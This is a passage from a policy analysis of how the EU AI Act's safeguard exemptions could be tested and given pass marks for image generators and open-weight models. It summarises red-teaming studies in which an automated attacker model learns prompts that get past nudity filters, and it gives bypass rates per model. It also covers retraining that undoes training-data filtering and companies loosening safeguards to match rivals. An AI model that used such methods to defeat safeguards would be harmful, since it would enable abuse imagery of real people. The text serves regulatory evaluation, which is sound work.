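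The new Colorado law also contains a small safety-measure exemption that matters to frontier model providers. The law doesn't cover a general chatbot if nobody markets or configures it for important decisions and its acceptable use policy prohibits using its output for them. An inspector can check the policy quickly, but the provider doesn't have to enforce it or measure how often employers ignore it, so Cox's policy on repeat infringers would have passed a similar test.

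### What made an exemption demanding

The wording of these exemptions explains little of the difference between them. Judges applied the word "reasonable" strictly to Cox in 2018 and very loosely to the New York employer in 2000. The difference depended more on what the judges examined and who had asked them to examine it.

| Condition | Who gave it content | Time taken | What they mainly examined |
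|---|---|---|---|
| Need to protect the engine | Manufacturers and approval authorities, then the EU Court | 13 to 15 years | Performance in normal driving |
| "Reasonably implemented" policy | US appeals courts | About 9 years to a general test, 20 to the Cox ruling | Complaint procedures, then actual disconnections |
| "Standard technical measures" | Nobody | None agreed after 22 years | Nothing |
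| Reasonable care against harassment | Employers and lower courts | Judges already deferred to policies before 1998 | Often only whether a policy existed |
| "Effective" compliance programme | Sentencing Commission, then prosecutors | Defined from the start, with a major revision after 13 years | Design, good faith and results |

In the stricter rulings, judges compared a company's claims with what happened in ordinary use. The judges in the diesel litigation asked how the car performed in cold weather, and those in the 2018 Cox case asked how many customers stayed disconnected. Under Article 5(1a), the comparable evidence would be how often real users obtain prohibited images and how quickly the provider responds to complaints. A list of installed filters would be closer to the New York employer's policy.

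Someone must also have a reason and the means to challenge the accepted reading. Car buyers wanted their money back, and the music companies could afford years of litigation. A harassed employee usually has less money and less access to evidence than the employer. Most victims of sexual deepfakes are in a similar position, so the AI Office's power to demand documents is especially important.

The interpreter's independence matters for the same reason. The German authority had approved the software it was later asked to judge, and the internet services could block any technical measure that would have bound them. The Commission will face a milder version of the German authority's problem if safeguards it endorses in its guidelines later fail.

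Finally, the exemption must protect a company from liability it fears. The 2018 ruling made the repeat-infringer policy a serious obligation, but the Supreme Court removed much of the pressure to comply in 2026 without interpreting "reasonably implemented". The value of Ohio's defence likewise depends on how likely a business is to lose a data breach lawsuit.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

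The judges who ruled on diesel cars could interpret the exception in light of a precise target, because EU law limited nitrogen oxides from a car of the Caddy's generation to 180 milligrams per kilometre. A judge in an AI case won't have such a target, because there is no official limit on how many forbidden pictures an image generator may produce. A court that wants to read "adequate" strictly would first have to decide what the safeguards should achieve.

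AI cases will also be rarer, and the rulings will go out of date faster. American judges had written tens of thousands of opinions on job discrimination by 1999, enough for employers and researchers to see patterns. The diesel ruling was still useful after 15 years because many of the cars were still on the road and their engines worked the same way. A ruling in 2041 on an image filter from 2026 would probably concern a product that nobody sells any more.

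Unlike an engine valve, an image filter faces people determined to get around it, so it can become inadequate without anyone changing it. The sentencing guidelines come closest to addressing this, because they call for organisations to reassess their risks periodically. A bad open-weight model can also be harder to withdraw than a bad car, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

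AI safeguards should be easier to judge than employment decisions in one important respect, because an expert can test them directly. The expert can give an image generator the same thousand prompts before and after a change to its filter and count the failures. A judge in an employment case can't rerun the decision with an applicant of a different race, so the judge has to infer the employer's motive from documents. Edelman and colleagues found the most deference in cases that required this kind of inference. A court that accepts a provider's written policy as proof of adequate safeguards would have much less excuse than the judges in those cases.

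## Testing a safeguard and setting a pass mark

An expert can measure a safeguard's bypass rate by sending an image generator a thousand forbidden requests and counting how often the safeguard fails. A second expert can test the same product in the same week and get a rate several times higher without either making a mistake. The rate is of little use to a court or regulator until someone has settled what counts as a failure, what kind of user is assumed to be attempting the bypass, and how many attempts that user may make.

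### Bypass rates of leading image models

*RISE* (2026), which provides unusually careful figures, tested automated attacks on commercial image generators. An open-weight language model wrote prompts meant to produce female nudity, which the services prohibit. It learned from the results of 2,500 image requests, then used its five most successful approaches in a second stage of 1,500 requests. Each prompt was tried three times and counted as a success if at least one image broke the rule, so the second-stage rates are based on at most 500 prompts per image model.

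| Model | First stage, confirmed by people | Second stage, flagged by an AI judge | Second stage, confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 1.52% | 5.06% | 3.27% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 5.72% | 15.80% | 9.47% |
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | 5.16% | 24.44% | 13.33% |

The highest rate was for DALL·E 3, which OpenAI has retired. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* set the model's shutdown for 12 May 2026. The lowest rate, 3.27%, was measured on 500 prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 5%.

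The study tested nudity in general, but the EU ban covers only identifiable people, so none of these figures is the bypass rate that matters under Article 5(1a). A service might be much stricter about photographs of real people than about images of invented ones, or the safeguards on its photo editor might be easier to bypass than those on its text prompt.

### What to settle before counting

The choice of prohibited output can change the result more than the choice of product. *RISE* estimates that Nano Banana 2 let through 47% of attempts at self-injury images, about five times its rate for nudity, and that GPT-Image-2 let through 31% of attempts at hateful or dehumanising images. People also agreed less about these categories, where a judgement can depend on whether a red liquid looks like blood. A provider that reports one average for all harmful images can easily hide a poor result in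 the category the law prohibits.

The type of user a test assumes matters as much. An automated attacker that learns from thousands of requests resembles a very determined person, while the reporters who tested Grok in early 2026 were closer to casual users. According to the security company Malwarebytes, a follow-up round still produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts (67%), even when the reporters said that the people shown had not consented. These failures required no sophisticated attack, although some of the images may have been too mild to fall under the EU ban.

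A regulator needs both kinds of test, because a product that fails against casual users is plainly inadequate, but one that passes may still fail against the people most likely to abuse it. For this reason, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for testers to try as hard to defeat safeguards as the criminals in the provider's own risk scenarios would.

"Attempt" also needs a definition, because a provider could truthfully quote a lower figure by counting each picture instead of each prompt. DALL·E 3's figure was 13.33% per prompt, with three pictures from each prompt. If the three pictures were independent, that would be only about 4.7% per picture.

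Old test sets make safeguards look better than they are. *RISE* reran earlier attack methods, some with reported success rates of roughly 30%, and their success rates fell to almost zero under its stricter judging. Providers had often blocked the older prompts, and the earlier studies had often counted harmless pictures as successes. A provider that tested its filter only with these methods in 2026 could have reported a bypass rate near zero for a product that a newer attack defeated in 3% to 13% of cases.

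The AI judge also needs testing, because people confirmed only 55% to 65% of the successes it flagged in the second stage. Automated judges are still useful for sorting large numbers of pictures, but when a rate decides whether a company pays a fine, people should decide which pictures count as successes under a written definition, and a second person should check a sample of those decisions.

Finally, a filter can achieve a bypass rate of zero by refusing every request. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that accounts for this by scoring how well AI models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether refusals hold under common attacks.

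Suppose an image service receives one million prohibited and 50 million lawful requests a month. A stricter setting cuts its bypass rate from 3% to 1% but raises wrongful refusals from 1% to 5%. Each month, it blocks 20,000 more prohibited requests and two million more lawful ones, or 100 lawful requests for each prohibited one. Many people would accept that trade-off to prevent sexual abuse, but a regulator should know how large it is. The lawful test requests must also be hard to tell from prohibited ones, such as requests for medical drawings or swimwear, because almost any filter will allow a landscape.

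### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Over ten attempts, a bypass rate of 3% becomes about 26%, and a rate of 13% becomes about 75%.

Real attempts aren't independent. If a filter always gives the same answer to the same prompt, repeating a blocked prompt ten times achieves nothing. An average of 3% could also combine two kinds of user. If three people in every hundred know a method that always works and the other 97 never succeed, only 3% of users get a forbidden picture in ten attempts, not 26%.

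Users also learn from failed attempts, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. If a user's chance of success starts at 3% and rises by three percentage points with each attempt, it reaches 30% on the tenth, and the chance of at least one success in the ten attempts is about 84%. The automated attacker in *RISE* improved similarly. Its confirmed success rate rose between the two stages by a factor of 1.7 for Nano Banana 2, 2.2 for GPT-Image-2 and 2.6 for DALL·E 3. When users share working prompts, others don't have to find them by trial and error.

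A regulator can avoid much of this difficulty by counting people instead of prompts. Each tester would get, say, 50 attempts and could change their approach after every refusal. The result would be the share of testers who succeeded at least once. Account suspensions would then count in the provider's favour, as they should.

### How many clean tests are enough

It takes far more tests to show that a safeguard is good than to show that it is bad. Forty-three prompts were more than enough to show that Grok's was bad.

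If the true bypass rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n.

If a safeguard passes n tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. A hundred tests without a failure show only that the rate is probably below 3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

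Even a bypass rate of 0.1% may be too high. A service that receives a million prohibited requests a month would still let 1,000 through, while one that receives 10,000 would let through ten. To hold the large service to ten as well, a regulator would have to require a rate of 0.001%, which takes about 300,000 tests without a bypass to show. A single pass mark for all providers therefore allows many more victims from the popular ones, while a limit on the total number of victims would make the requirement for those providers extremely strict.

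Requiring 3,000 tests without a failure is also harsher than it appears. A filter with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, would pass only 22% of the time. A longer test that allows a few failures is fairer. Four or fewer failures in 10,000 tests support the same limit, and a filter with a true failure rate of 0.02% would pass about 95% of the time, compared with 55% in the shorter test.

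The provider must not be able to choose which test to report. A filter that lets through exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-prompt test by luck. If its provider runs the test 20 times with new prompts, the filter has a 64% chance of passing at least once. An authority should therefore ask for the results of every run, including those the provider abandoned.

This arithmetic assumes that each prompt adds new information. If the 3,000 prompts are 30 ideas with 100 rewordings each, and the versions of each idea tend to fail or succeed together, the evidence is closer to 30 tests. The upper limit is then about 10%, a hundred times what the provider's report would suggest.

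### The state of the art as a moving pass mark

A legislature can avoid choosing a number by requiring safeguards to work as well as the best available ones. The pass mark then changes as the technology does. In the first stage of *RISE*, people confirmed that safeguards failed for 40.1% of prompts on the image platform Leonardo.ai, compared with 1.52% for GPT-Image-2. Without first deciding how much risk is acceptable, an authority could ask Leonardo.ai why its product failed 26 times as often in the same kind of test.

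"State of the art" could still mean several things. Suppose five providers have bypass rates of 2%, 4%, 6%, 20% and 40%. If the pass mark is the best rate, four of them fail. If it is the middle rate, two fail. An authority might also allow rates up to twice the best, in which case the first two pass. If the best provider then improves from 2% to 0.5%, that mark falls from 4% to 1%, and the second provider fails even though its own rate is still 4%.

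This comparison is weak when every provider performs poorly. If the five rates are 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%, a company at 30% matches the industry median. Recital 12 also requires a demonstrable effect, so such a company cannot rely on the comparison alone, but an authority applying this second condition must again decide how much effect is enough.

If the law judged each company's safeguards against those of its competitors, the pass mark could fall. Malwarebytes reports a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit research group, which found that some companies' safety frameworks let them weaken their safeguards to match their competitors'. The study warned that several companies might relax their policies one after another. Each would then still pass, because its competitors' safeguards would be weaker too.

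A sensible reading of "available" would prevent this. If a safeguard worked last year and a company switched it off to match a rival, it is still available. The state of the art should therefore fall only if new attacks make the old safeguards less effective. To apply this reading, an authority has to keep records of providers' past rates, measured the same way each time.

### Open-weight models

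Downloaded copies of a model keep only the safeguards built into it, so a bypass rate measured on the developer's website is nearly irrelevant to an open-weight release. One built-in safeguard is keeping dangerous material out of the training data.

In a hypothetical example, a developer's previous model scored 35% on a hacking test. Its new model would have scored 90%, but the developer removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the score to 80%.

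Whether this safeguard is adequate depends on what the released model is compared with. It scores about a ninth lower than an unfiltered version, but more than twice as high as the previous model, since the developer has given up 10 points of a 55-point gain. The safeguard would therefore pass a legal test that required only some reduction in risk, but fail one that required the released model to be no more dangerous than its predecessor.

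These scores measure ability, so a pass mark would be a maximum score rather than a maximum bypass rate. They also apply only to the model as its developer trained it, and someone with the weights can try to teach it the missing material.

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* examined the same problem in image models whose developers remove pictures of children from the training data. As a legal stand-in for the forbidden output, the researchers used pictures of a child wearing glasses. They found that further training could restore a model's ability to produce such pictures even if the filtering had been perfect. Filtering also harmed lawful uses, making the models worse at producing playgrounds, and at producing young women in response to words such as "mother".

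A useful test of an open-weight safeguard would therefore measure how much effort it takes to undo the safeguard. A regulator could give testers a fixed budget to try to remove it, such as €1,000 of computing time and a week's work, and then measure the model again. In the hacking example, the 80% score would be only the starting point. For sexual deepfakes, this test would go further than Article 5(1a), which leaves out significant technical modification, but it suits the broader duty in Article 55 to reduce systemic risks.

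Retraining still takes skill and money, so filtering may stop many casual users even if it can't stop an expert. Platforms that host models can add some protection by removing versions altered for abuse.

### Who may run the tests

A tester who tries to make a model generate child sexual abuse material can commit a serious crime by succeeding. If 1% of prompts got past the safeguard, a test of 3,000 prompts would create about 30 illegal images.

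Recital 13 of the European Union's amending law only partly addresses this. Under the recital, the ban should not prevent the use of an AI system where a "without right" defence applies under national law. EU criminal law on child abuse material punishes conduct committed "without right", which lets member states protect people who have a legitimate reason for it. The uses covered by the recital include red-teaming and evaluation to check whether a system complies with the ban.

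The defence has to come from national law, so a tester who is protected in one member state may not be in another. According to recital 15, the AI Act's bans don't prevent prosecution under criminal law. The wording also fits a provider checking its own product better than an academic comparing safeguards for a journal article. A careful researcher would get written permission from the authorities before starting. In November 2025, the British government proposed a more direct solution, under which ministers would authorise particular AI developers and child protection organisations to test models.

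Testing with harmless image requests avoids the legal risk but gives weaker evidence. A model that can't draw a child wearing glasses probably can't produce abuse images of children either. If the model can draw that child, the test doesn't show whether its other safeguards would block abuse images. Evidence is also hard to get for images of adults, and Mantzarlis concluded that outsiders can't verify the safeguards of the biggest nudifier sites.

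Government institutes are well placed to do the most sensitive work because they can handle secret information about weapons and arrange legal protection for their staff. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested leading models before release under voluntary agreements, so it depends on the companies' cooperation, unlike the EU's AI Office.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also let in outside evaluators, on terms they set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

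| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six staff of METR; other evaluators have less access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each evaluator |
| Publication | No company veto over METR's reports; narrower rights for others | Independent |
| Company's powers | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

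Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. But bank examiners have legal powers and the bank can't end the arrangement, whereas the METR staff are there because Anthropic invited them.

A company's power to redact can matter more than its lack of a veto. The company may have a good reason to remove the evidence behind an evaluator's conclusion, such as keeping it from competitors, but readers then can't check the conclusion. A regulator could solve this by requiring companies to give it the unredacted version in confidence.

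Evaluations are also limited in scope. An evaluator hired to study dangerous autonomy may never look at the image filter, but the public could easily assume the evaluator has checked everything the company sells.

### A number or a safety case

The main alternative to a numerical pass mark is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written them. The provider divides its main claim into smaller ones and supports each with tests or reasoning. A regulator then looks for weak points.

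The best argument for a numerical pass mark is that a company can't avoid it by argument. If the rule is that no more than 1% of determined testers may bypass the safeguard within 50 attempts, a small provider and an inspector can both find out whether a product passes. If 300 independent testers each make 50 attempts and none succeeds, that is enough to show compliance at 95% confidence. The inspector doesn't need to be as expert as the company's engineers, and a court can enforce the result without hearing from opposing experts on what "reasonable" means.

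Safety cases have failed badly because they lacked such a check. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the safety case was full of errors and that competent work would have identified the fire hazard. The people responsible for it had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because of its long record, and they treated the safety case as a formality.

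The best argument for a safety case is that some harms are too rare and too serious to measure by counting failures. Suppose the acceptable rate for giving useful help with a biological weapon is one in a million requests. Showing that a model meets this rate would take about three million tests without a failure. If an expert needed ten minutes to judge each answer, the work would take 500,000 hours, or nearly 280 years of full-time work for one person. The regulator therefore has to rely partly on reasoning about what the model knows, who could misuse it and what would stop them.

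A safety case can also expose an error that a single number would hide. Suppose a provider has three safeguards that miss 10%, 20% and 5% of forbidden requests when tested separately. If their failures are independent, only

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.1%

of requests get past all three. If the prompts that fool the best safeguard also fool the other two, the rate is 5%, fifty times higher. A provider that writes a safety case has to explain why it expects the failures to be independent, and a good reviewer will ask to see a test of all three together.

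The argument for a numerical pass mark is stronger for sexual deepfakes, because the forbidden output is fairly easy to recognise. A person who needs a minute for each picture can judge 3,000 in 50 hours. A provider would still have to explain how it handles complaints and repairs, which a bypass rate doesn't measure. For the catastrophic risks under Article 55, a regulator will need safety cases, but it can set numerical limits for the parts that testers can measure, such as how often a filter misses a known kind of attack.
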